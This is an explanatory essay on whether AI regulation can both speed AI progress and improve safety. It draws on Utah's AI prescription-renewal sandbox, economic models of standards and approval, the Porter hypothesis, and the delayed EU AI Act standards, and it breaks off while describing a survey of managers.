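# Can regulation speed up AI capability and improve safety at once?

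## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Some policymakers, companies and researchers claim that well-designed rules can make artificial intelligence (AI) safer and also make it advance or spread faster. Governments regulate AI mainly to prevent harm, and much of the political argument over such rules is based on the opposite assumption, that making AI safer slows it down.

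In January 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to let software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce promised patients faster access to their medicines in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and the state says on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that safety and quality will stay at the level patients expect. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software prescribes alone and reviewers sample about 10% of its decisions. Doctronic says its software matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported. In April, 11 of the 14 members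 of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, which the state answered a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The general claim is that, under a particular rule, AI capability is higher or grows faster, and harm from AI is lower, than under some named alternative. Utah promises only faster renewals at the same standard of safety. Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, defends another modest version, in which narrow procedural duties such as documentation and record-keeping improve safety considerably while hindering innovation little. Those effects alone would not speed up capability, but Herbosch adds that regulation can also promote innovation through legal certainty and public trust. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, explicitly makes the full claim that both outcomes improve: "well-designed regulation can deliver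 both."

Other supporters work in computer science, business and government. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call the choice between regulation and the spread of AI a false one. Ron De Jesus, a corporate privacy officer, argues in Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025) that people share more of the data AI developers need when they feel protected. Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, reports a similar view from state senator Barry Finegold.

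The US government has mostly taken the other side. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and in September 2026 the presidential technology adviser Michael Kratsios pressed for lighter rules abroad, as TechRadar reported in *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Some economists are sceptical for different reasons. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) accept that regulation has a role but doubt that regulators know enough about a fast-moving technology to target it well. They point out that the 2021 first draft of the European Union's AI Act ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models.

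### Two kinds of progress, two kinds of safety

"Capability" can mean frontier capability, which is what the most advanced models can do, whether or not the public may use them. It can also mean deployed capability, which is what AI systems in use do for people and firms. The gap between the two is often wide. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's account of this gap with legal software. A company builds a better language model, someone turns that model into a research tool, and someone then has to persuade law firms to adopt the tool. A rule could speed up the last step without affecting the first. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) also distinguishes capability from social value, since a capable system may go unused or serve no good purpose.

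The pace of progress is how quickly frontier or deployed capability rises, as distinct from its level at a given date. A six-month review of each product delays every launch by six months, but products may keep improving at the same rate if firms develop the next one during the review. Evidence that a rule shortened the wait for approval is therefore not evidence that it sped up progress.

Safety also divides into product safety and catastrophic risk. Product safety concerns how often and how severely a deployed system harms its users or others, for example by renewing a drug that a patient should have stopped taking. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass harm through misuse of AI or loss of human control over it, which checking prescriptions does not reduce. For a sense of scale, New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, sets the threshold for "critical harm"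 at 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Herbosch.

These distinctions matter most where frontier progress may add to the danger. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported slowing frontier AI development. Anyone who shares their worry would consider a rule that sped it up a safety failure. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Daniel Castro replies that more capable AI also provides better tools for finding and fixing dangers.

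### The instruments

Premarket approval is permission a firm must get from a regulator before selling a product, usually by showing that the product is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for high-risk medical devices.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which gives firms a reason to be careful beforehand. A legislature can reduce liability with a safe harbour, which protects firms from lawsuits or penalties if they meet stated conditions.

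Standards are written technical specifications for how to build, test or document a product. In the EU, if a firm follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the law.

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, with guidance, exemptions or both. The Doctronic agreement is one example. The Utah Department of Commerce says that it removes barriers temporarily and watches the results before making policy, and that admission to its programme is not an endorsement of the product.

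Governments can also fund shared testing facilities, where developers try out systems with equipment or expertise that few of them could afford alone.

In principle these tools reach different combinations of progress and safety:

| Instrument | Progress it could plausibly speed | Safety it could plausibly improve |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Deployed capability | Product safety; catastrophic risk only if the standard covers dangerous abilities |
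| Regulatory sandbox | Deployed capability | Product safety |
| Lighter premarket approval | Deployed capability and the pace of new products | Product safety, if liability and standards take over the work of screening |
| Clearer liability | Deployed capability | Product safety; catastrophic risk only weakly, because the damage can exceed what a firm owns |
| Shared testing facilities | Deployed capability, perhaps frontier capability | Product safety and catastrophic risk |

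Most rows join deployed capability to product safety. A success there, however well documented, leaves the frontier question open.

### When a rule can improve both

A firm that already uses its staff and money well can become safer only by slowing down, because longer testing finds more faults but postpones the launch. On a graph of speed against safety, the firm's best available combinations form a downward-sloping curve, and a rule that requires more testing moves the firm along it to a safer, slower point. Speed and safety can both rise only if the firm or the market starts inside the curve, where something is being wasted.

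*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a worked example of such waste. One company builds a general-purpose model, a second adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule and an equal split, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. Neither adds more because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but keeps only half the revenue that work brings in.

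Now suppose a regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the first company and 1 from the finished product. This doubles safety, and each company receives 0.5 in revenue, spends 0.25, and earns 0.25, which is more than before. Without a binding rule, the companies could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because the one that moves last would profit by skimping once the other had done its share.

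A badly placed rule has the opposite effect. If the regulator requires a safety level of only 0.49, and only from the second company, the first can stop spending on safety and leave its partner to meet the requirement. The product then ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than with no rule.

These numbers measure safety and profit, not speed. Laufer and colleagues also build a version of the model with product performance as a second attribute, and in one simulated case floors on both companies raise safety without reducing performance. But the gain in profit depends on the assumption that customers pay more for safer products. If the harm falls on people other than its customers, a firm may not be able to charge more for safety, and the rule could just cost it money.

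A rule can also push an industry away from the curve. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that this happened with nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were working on dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission would consider only "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although experts at the time did not regard them as the most promising design for efficiency or safety.

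### Compared with what?

Whether a rule speeds up AI or slows it down depends on what would have been there instead. Utah law ordinarily reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the Doctronic agreement relaxes the existing rules and should speed things up. But if the alternative were a market in which anyone may sell prescribing software, the same agreement, with its 250 supervised renewals, would be a restriction. A supporter and a critic could disagree about its effect on speed and both be right, because they have different alternatives in mind.

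The favourite historical example of people who say regulation can do both has this problem. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its first general rule for small commercial drones, which the US Department of Transportation presented as supporting innovation while keeping the airspace safe. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the clarity of the rule with a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. But before the rule, commercial operators had been applying to the FAA for individual exemptions. Cooley's *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016), a law firm's client alert, observed that the new operating conditions were little looser than those in the exemptions the agency had already been granting. The rule seems mostly to have removed the need to apply each time. That is a real improvement on case-by-case permission, but it is very little evidence about whether the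 rule was better than having no rule.

A complete absence of rules is rare. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1. Herbosch points out that the ban would have left the common law in force, so judges in different states would have gone on applying old liability doctrines to AI, probably inconsistently. Firms would have faced regulatory uncertainty, not knowing which rules applied to a product or how a court would read them. A clear rule might well be better than that, but a different clear rule might be better still, and advocates seldom compare one clear rule with another.

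So removing a rule can also be well-designed regulation. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical device types for which the FDA had eased its requirements and found more new technology, with no increase in severe adverse events (reported injuries, deaths or malfunctions linked to a medical product). Rogers attributes this to standards and liability taking the place of the review that the FDA had dropped. If so, the devices were regulated throughout, and the result favours one mix of regulatory instruments over another, not regulation or deregulation in general.

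### What good evidence would look like

Evidence for the claim has to measure both outcomes, but much of the material in circulation covers only one. Abiri's case that rules do not slow innovation rests largely on company surveys, funding and investment flows, none of which measure whether harm fell. The Department of Transportation's release on drones cited an industry forecast of $82 billion for the economy, which is only a prediction about one outcome. Harm is harder to count than money, and *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking it. Such tracking should measure harm per use, because if twice as many patients use a device, injury reports may double even though the device is no more dangerous. A study may also fail to detect more harm because its data are poor.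 Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier draft of Rogers's study, described some of the draft's adverse-event results as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy.

The evidence must also include a credible comparison group. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites aviation, where safety improved more than 1,000-fold as rules grew stricter. But engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades, and there was no unregulated airline industry for comparison, so we can't tell from that figure how much of the improvement was due to regulation. One way to address this is difference-in-differences, in which researchers take the change in a group affected by a new rule and subtract the change in a similar group that was not affected. If yearly product launches rise from 10 to 18 in the first group and from 10 to 13 in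 the second, the estimated effect of the rule is five extra launches a year, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

Researchers then have to rule out selection effects, which are differences caused by who was admitted to a scheme rather than by what the scheme did. These are especially likely in sandboxes, because firms choose to apply and regulators pick the promising ones, which might have raised more money and caused fewer accidents anyway. Comparing admitted firms with firms that applied and narrowly missed admission is far more informative than comparing them with the industry at large.

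Finally, the effect has to hold for the whole industry as well as for the participants. A sandbox that helps its members win investors may draw money away from their competitors without increasing total innovation. Small trials can also understate benefits. The economist Raghuram Rajan notes in Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* that they don't capture how some products become more useful as more people join. They also miss rare harms. If Doctronic's software made a particular mistake once in 10,000 renewals, there would be about a 2.5% chance of it appearing among the 250 that a physician checks in a given class of drug. Over a million renewals, it would happen about a hundred times.

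## Why would a rule make innovation faster?

Economists have described three kinds of waste that a well-designed rule might reduce: sales that never happen because buyers cannot judge quality, products that firms shelve because they fear a ban, and profitable improvements that managers overlook. A rule might also create losses by causing delays, imposing costs that small firms cannot afford, and giving established companies a way to keep rivals out.

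### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) took used cars as an example to show how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of what they are selling. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars must sell at the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Cutting the price lowers the average quality further, because the owners of the best remaining cars will no longer sell. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

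Akerlof did not work out what happens if an inspector admits only cars of quality 1 or more, but it follows from his numbers. At a price of 2, every owner of an admitted car will sell. The average admitted car has a quality of 1.5 and is worth 2.25 to a buyer. The inspector excludes half the cars, but the other half all sell, whereas none sold before. Similarly, a hospital that cannot tell reliable diagnostic software from unreliable software may buy neither, and a careful developer then cannot recover the cost of being careful.

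In this example, though, an honest label reading "quality 1 or more" would work just as well as a ban on bad cars. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and professional licences as institutions that reassure buyers, and most of these are private. He also warns that such institutions can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) argue in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* that governments have a reason to require approval instead of relying on labels and brands, because the power to refuse a product makes firms produce evidence they would otherwise not pay for. In their model, nobody knows the product's true quality, but the firm has a better estimate than the regulator. The firm can run up to two tests at its own expense before it applies, and the regulator sets a higher bar than the firm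 would.

In a simplified case, suppose the firm and the regulator see the same record. Experience with the product amounts to two successes in five trials, an expected quality of 0.4, and the regulator requires 0.42. Without the regulator, the firm would launch at once, since a test costs money and doesn't improve the product. With the regulator, it must run a test. A success brings the record to three in six, or 0.5, and the product passes. After a failure, the firm must either test again or give up.

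Buyers then have the test results as well. Carpenter and colleagues model users who try one product at a time and bear a cost whenever they switch. These users move to good new products sooner when testing has reduced the uncertainty, even if they are indifferent to risk and average quality is no higher. Carpenter and colleagues cite as real-world support a 2003 study by Law, which linked US state food regulation to higher consumption of the regulated foods, although the states did not have this kind of approval system.

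The result depends on switching being hard. If it were easy, uncertainty could even attract buyers, because they could try a risky product and then drop it. A programmer can try a coding assistant for an afternoon and cancel, but a hospital that has rebuilt its procedures around a piece of software cannot leave so easily. The effect also disappears if the public thinks that the regulator is incompetent or colludes with the firm, or if users never see the test results. The model leaves out many of the costs of approval, so it cannot show that approval is worth having.

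### Waiting for an answer

Firms can hold back too. Suppose a product costs 100 to build and will earn 180 if the government allows it and nothing if the government bans it. If the firm thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it expects revenue of 90 and a loss of 10, so it waits.

Then the legislature passes a clear rule that permits the product if the firm spends an amount *c* on safety. The firm now earns 180 − 100 − *c*, or 80 − *c*. If *c* is 30, it makes 50 and goes ahead. Any *c* below 80 advances both goals, because customers get a product they would not have had and the firm has paid to make it safer. (The safety gain is relative to the same product without the spending, or to whatever riskier thing customers were using before, since a product that is never built harms nobody.) If *c* is above 80, the firm would lose money by going ahead, so the rule is effectively a ban.

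Uncertainty can delay even a product that looks profitable. If the product would earn 220 instead of 180, building it immediately has an expected profit of 10. But a firm that waits for the government's decision, and builds only if the answer is yes, has an even chance of making 120, for an expected profit of 60. Waiting is therefore more profitable unless the delay would reduce the firm's revenue by more than about 45%.

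If nobody feared a ban, the same rule has no such benefit, because the firm would have built the product anyway and made 80, and now it makes 80 − *c*. Most real cases lie in between. With a one-in-five chance of a ban, a firm that cannot wait expects to make 44 by building the original product now, so the rule improves its position only if *c* is below 36. How much a clear rule helps therefore depends on how likely firms thought a ban was, which lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate.

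Some evidence suggests that predictability itself matters. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reports a 2010 study by Johnstone, Haščič and Popp in which the stability of environmental rules affected innovation separately from their strictness. For AI, the economist Furman, in *Regulating AI*, worries about the dozens of state laws in force in the United States in 2024 and the hundreds more proposed, and wants federal law to override them. That would bring certainty only if the federal law were itself stable. A firm that expects Congress to rewrite the law in two years may wait for the new version.

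### Rules that provoke invention

The boldest argument comes from environmental policy. In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School wrote that strict environmental regulation often improves a company's competitive position. He and Claas van der Linde developed the idea in 1995, mainly from case studies. They saw pollution as a sign of waste, since a factory has usually paid for the material it emits. A rule that makes managers look for ways to pollute less may therefore lead them to cheaper production methods. Porter and van der Linde called the savings "innovation offsets" and thought they would repay part of the cost of complying, and sometimes more than all of it.

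They meant only rules that leave the method to industry, reward continuous improvement instead of fixing one technology, and keep uncertainty as low as possible. A limit on emissions can do this, unlike an order to install a particular filter.

In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer distinguished three forms of the Porter hypothesis:

- The weak form holds that well-designed regulation leads to more innovation, whether or not the innovation pays.
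- The narrow form holds that flexible rules produce more innovation than prescriptive ones.
- The strong form holds that the innovation often more than repays the cost of the rule, leaving firms more competitive.

Only the strong form was controversial. Ambec and colleagues trace the idea that regulation can spur invention to the 1930s, and they note that economists had long preferred flexible rules.

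The forms support different claims about AI. *The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024) argues that containing catastrophic risk will take inventions beyond today's models, and that regulation must create the incentive for that research. This is a version of the weak form. It could be right, and developers could invent much better safety tools, without AI becoming more capable. The claim that a rule will also speed up capability needs something closer to the strong form.

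Palmer, Oates and Portney objected in 1995 that a firm wouldn't need a regulator to make it switch to a cleaner process if that process were also more profitable. Ambec and colleagues collect several answers. A manager may keep putting off an investment because the cost comes now and the benefit later. Managers who know the true cost of a new technology may exaggerate it to get more money from head office. Firms may also invest too little because rivals can copy their discoveries, until a rule forces all of them to adopt the better technology. Copying seems the most relevant to AI safety, since a published method for catching errors helps every developer, not only the one that paid for it.

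Firms do miss profitable opportunities. In a Canadian programme called Enviroclub, consultants helped groups of small and medium-sized firms find ways to prevent pollution, and all of the first 187 projects made money. But the programme required each firm to carry out a profitable project, so this record shows little about how common such projects are. The programme also relied on consultants, not regulators, to find them.

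### What the tests found

The weak form has the most support, though the results depend on which patents are counted. Jaffe and Palmer found that when the cost of controlling pollution rose by 1%, spending on research and development rose by 0.15%, but they found no significant link with the number of successful patent applications. Later studies that counted only environmental patents did find a positive link. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 58 papers from around the world and also found a positive effect on green innovation. One reading is that rules mostly direct inventors towards the regulated problem. That would help safety, but it may be neutral for capability, or a loss if the same engineers would otherwise have been improving the product.

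Results for the narrow form are mixed. The best-known case in its favour is the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide, which switched from technological standards to tradable allowances in 1990. Power companies began burning low-sulphur coal, blended their fuels, upgraded their scrubbers, and moved responsibility for compliance from engineers to finance executives. Compliance cost far less than forecast, though it was still a net cost.

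Zhang and colleagues say their results confirm the narrow form, but they also found that command-and-control regulation, the prescriptive kind, was the most consistent and effective at driving green innovation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that flexibility is what drives innovation. *Impact of environmental regulation on regional innovation* found that market-based rules in China promoted innovation overall but inhibited it in less developed provinces. It also found that command-and-control rules there promoted innovation when mild and hindered it when strict.

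The strong form has done worst in tests. In the most complete one, Lanoie and colleagues (2011) used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries to trace the whole chain from regulation to profit. Companies that reported stricter rules innovated more, and the innovation improved their business performance. But the direct cost of the rules was larger than this gain, so the net effect was negative.

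The effect of regulation on productivity may improve with time. An earlier study by Lanoie and two co-authors, covering 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, found that stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and more than made up the loss by the fourth. Most other studies compared rules and productivity in the same year, so they would have missed this delayed gain. The finding is only modestly encouraging for AI, where several generations of models can be released and replaced in four years.

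*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole states, regions or countries than in studies of individual firms and industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong form, reasoning that innovation makes a country more competitive over time.

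A new rule may also raise a country's average productivity without making any firm better. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that weaker firms may leave the market when a rule arrives and that production may shift to more productive ones. This shift may still be good for the economy, but it isn't what Porter described.

Most of this research also measures how strict rules are by what firms spend on compliance, which does not distinguish well-designed rules from badly designed ones. Porter made his claim only about well-designed rules, so a poor average result does not refute it. But if supporters blame every failure on bad design, the claim can't be tested.

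### Delay and lost products

While a regulator reviews a product, people who would benefit from it go without. Furman lists some possible harms of slower AI, including cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery and road accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented. A review can prevent more deaths than the delay causes, or fewer. Suppose a medical tool would save 1,000 lives a year, and a six-month review catches a fault that would have killed 200 people before doctors noticed and corrected it. The delay leads to 500 deaths, and the review prevents 200. If doctors would have taken three years to notice the fault, and it killed 200 people each year, the review would prevent 600 deaths, which is more than the delay caused.

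Furman also says that the European Union's more extensive AI rules have slowed progress there. But the study he cites for this is about how the EU's data protection law affected venture investment, and it appeared in 2019, before the AI Act existed.

Approval requirements keep some products from ever reaching the market, as the economist Sam Peltzman argued about medicines in 1973. Grennan and Town (2015) write in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* that stricter testing gives buyers valuable information but delays products, makes them more expensive to launch and leaves fewer to choose from. In their own data on coronary stents, American doctors had 11 models available on average and European doctors 39. If three products would make profits of 20, 50 and 200 before an approval cost of 30 each, the first won't be launched. Society loses more than 20, because customers would have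 benefited too. This loss is almost invisible politically, because patients injured by a bad device know whom to blame, while those who would have been helped by a device that was never developed don't know it.

Carpenter and colleagues think that cost-benefit studies of regulation, including Peltzman's, make the opposite mistake by counting safety as the only benefit and ignoring confidence. Approval can both reduce the number of products and raise confidence in those that remain. If it cuts the number from ten to six but doubles the use of each, total use rises by a fifth. If use of each rises by only half, total use falls by a tenth. Theory cannot settle which of these happens in a given market.

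### Who can afford the rule, and who writes it

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they do not grow with sales. A $2 million safety file costs a firm with $200 million in sales 1% of its revenue, but it costs a firm with $4 million in sales half. The larger firm may benefit from the rule even if it complains about it. Ambec and colleagues describe a model by Mohr and Saha in which environmental limits raise prices and barriers to entry protect existing firms, so their profits rise without any innovation. Evidence that regulated companies are thriving therefore only weakly supports Porter's hypothesis.

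A rule can favour old products as well as old firms. In the 1970s, American air pollution rules were stricter for new power plants than for existing ones, and electric utilities responded by keeping old equipment longer. Such a rule can both slow the adoption of new technology and keep dirtier plants running. An AI law that required checks only on new systems could likewise give a hospital a reason to keep an older, worse one.

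Established firms may also shape the rule itself. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Furman's examples are medieval guilds and the American laws that require a hospital to prove an area needs a new facility before opening one. He says that enthusiasm for regulation among technology giants "should raise red flags", and he would leave AI to existing regulators such as the FDA, because large companies could capture a single AI super-regulator. Dividing oversight this way reduces the damage from any one capture, but an agency that deals with one industry all day is not obviously harder to capture.

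A regulator can also go easy on companies without being corrupt. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* discusses research by Clare Leaver on American public utility commissions, which found that commissioners with shorter terms reviewed utilities less often. Leaver argues that officials who worry about their reputations avoid decisions that would make companies complain, though new commissioners may also need time to learn the job. Either way, if the public sees a regulator as soft, its approval won't reassure buyers or bring the benefit it was supposed to.

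### When each side is right

Approval can speed up adoption where buyers cannot test a product themselves, where mistakes are hard to undo, and where people trust the body that approves it. Hospitals buying diagnostic software fit this description fairly well. An approval scheme would do little except delay programmers choosing a coding assistant, because they mostly do not fit it.

Clear rules speed up investment if firms are holding back for fear of a ban and if getting permission costs less than the profit at stake. Where developers already build and launch freely, there is no such delay for a rule to remove. The example also includes only one firm, and developers racing each other may behave differently.

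Porter's argument assumes that managers are overlooking possible savings, that the rule sets a goal but lets companies choose the method, and that there is enough time for the savings to appear. It is most plausible when the harm is also a kind of waste. For example, reducing a medical chatbot's wrong answers also makes the product better. The argument is less plausible for checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since this mainly protects people who aren't customers and may save the developer nothing.

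The critics' case is strongest where review is long relative to the product's life, where firms can find and fix faults cheaply after launch, and where small companies with good ideas must pay as much to comply as large ones. These conditions can easily exist alongside those that favour a rule. In hospital software, for example, some buyers may refuse to purchase without a certificate that some start-ups can't afford. Whether a rule speeds up innovation there depends largely on what the certificate costs.

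## Do clear standards make AI easier to bring to market, and safer?

Laws usually state an AI developer's duties in general terms. A law may require suitable training data or adequate accuracy without explaining how to check either. A technical standard explains how, including what to test and what to write down, so a firm can follow it instead of paying lawyers to guess what a regulator will accept.

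When a standard is clear, one test can serve many buyers. If 30 customers each want their own €10,000 audit, the seller pays €300,000, while a single assessment that all of them accept might cost €60,000. Clear standards can also save regulators time. The economist Ariel Stern found that the FDA reviewed new medical devices faster once it had published guidelines for them.

EU law also rewards products that follow a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity. Under the AI Act, this presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission explains in its request for standards. An authority can still object, but it has to show why following the standard was not enough.

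Two European standards bodies, which work together as CEN-CENELEC, draft these documents at the European Commission's request. National standards organisations comment on each draft during the enquiry stage and normally vote on the final text. The Commission then checks the published standard against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. The presumption begins only when the EU's Official Journal lists the standard.

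### A hiring tool with and without a standard

Suppose a company with 20 employees makes software that ranks job applicants, and wants to sell it in Germany, France and Spain. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists employment as a high-risk use. The company must therefore manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documents and logs, allow for human oversight, and make the tool accurate and secure. It also needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for all this. For hiring tools, the company judges its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

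Suppose its tests show that the tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. The Act requires the company to look for and reduce bias that could lead to discrimination, but sets no maximum gap. Without a standard, a German customer's lawyers may want to compare shortlisting rates, a French customer's may want to compare error rates, and a Spanish authority may decide two years later that neither test was good enough. The company can pay for every test anyone might ask for, run fewer and risk having them rejected, or stay out of the European market.

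With a harmonised standard, the company follows one procedure for choosing the tests and recording the results, and gives all three customers the same file. But the standard may not settle whether 20% against 16% is acceptable. Galisai (2026) argues that AI is hard to standardise because its outputs vary by chance, its behaviour depends on data, evaluation methods are immature, and systems change over their lifetime. Galisai proposes that general standards fix the process and the evidence, while separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. The company would then have no pass mark until somebody wrote a profile for hiring.

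In practice it has much less than that. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the Act. It covers quality management systems. EVS, the Estonian standards body, says the standard makes it clearer how companies can show that they comply, especially with Article 17 of the Act. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). But the EU had already decided in July to let all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. Our company's greatest need is therefore the one the standard helps with least, deciding how to test for bias.

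### Late standards and moving deadlines

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, before most of the standards existed. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted a measure they called exceptional and temporary, which let some drafts skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version, and work on that version would begin immediately after publication (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This gets a standard out sooner, but firms know from the first day that a revision is coming.

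Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard on one of the Act's central duties, went out for enquiry only in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, reached the same stage that month, more than 15 months after its listed due date. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, is planned for publication in January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 still in development.

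The EU therefore postponed the duties. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. That was six days before the duties for hiring tools would have begun. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) gives the final dates:

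| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III: stand-alone uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I: AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law uses fixed dates, so the duties could still take effect before the standards are ready. The logging standard is due on 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes about three months over it, as it did with the quality management standard, firms will have roughly three more months to apply it before the duties start.

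The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, acknowledges in its preamble that delayed standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. This indirectly supports the theory that standards make compliance easier, since it describes what happened without them. The preamble also expresses the hope that future standards will reduce legal uncertainty and costs.

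The postponement makes job applicants wait another 16 months for the protections, and it leaves companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 with no advantage over competitors that waited. After seeing one deadline postponed, firms may reasonably expect the next one to be postponed too.

*Testbed Europe* takes this objection further. It describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation, in which authorities learn from AI sandboxes and other sources and recommend changes to the rules. It concludes that the Act is less stable than people would like to believe. The July amendment did change more than dates. For example, it narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk.

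Regulators can revise rules without leaving firms uncertain, however. A firm can plan around a rule that will change in three years if it knows which version applies to the product it is building now. The EU created uncertainty by changing the start date days before the duties were due to begin, after firms had already had to decide whether to prepare.

### Voluntary standards and the case for one national rule

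Firms can also follow standards that no law requires. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) but has no certification scheme.

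These documents can work better across borders than an EU standard, because a buyer in any country can ask for them. They are also quicker to adopt, since firms don't have to wait for a legislature. But neither creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A company that holds an ISO certificate may be able to reuse much of its paperwork in Europe, but it still has to show that its product meets European law.

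The United States has a different problem, because each state can write its own AI rules. If complying with each state's law costs $50,000, a company selling in 20 states with different laws pays $1 million, however small it is. A single federal law would remove most of that cost whether it was strict or lenient, so the savings are as much a reason for a strong law as for a weak one. Supporters of federal pre-emption, which means overriding state law, sometimes cite the cost of differing state laws to argue for weak rules or none. The states could also remove part of the cost themselves by all accepting the same technical standard.

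The advantage of different state laws is that people can compare their results. A mistake in a national law affects the whole country at once, as happened when the nuclear regulator accepted only proven reactor designs.

Congress has not settled the matter. Only one of the AI bills in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) had become law by 3 August 2026. That was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. Some narrow bills, such as one on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, would override state law, but none had moved past introduction. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, so a general federal law will probably need agreement between a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

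### How managers react to AI rules

A survey experiment on American managers gives more direct evidence about behaviour. In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, questioned 1,245 managers in health care, transport and retail, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. A control group read a short text that mentioned safety, bias and privacy but no law. Four other groups, chosen at random, read about one of the following instead:

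- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law on AI
- the approach of the federal agency for their own industry, such as the FDA for health care
- existing law that already applies to AI, such as liability and civil rights law
- California's new data privacy law

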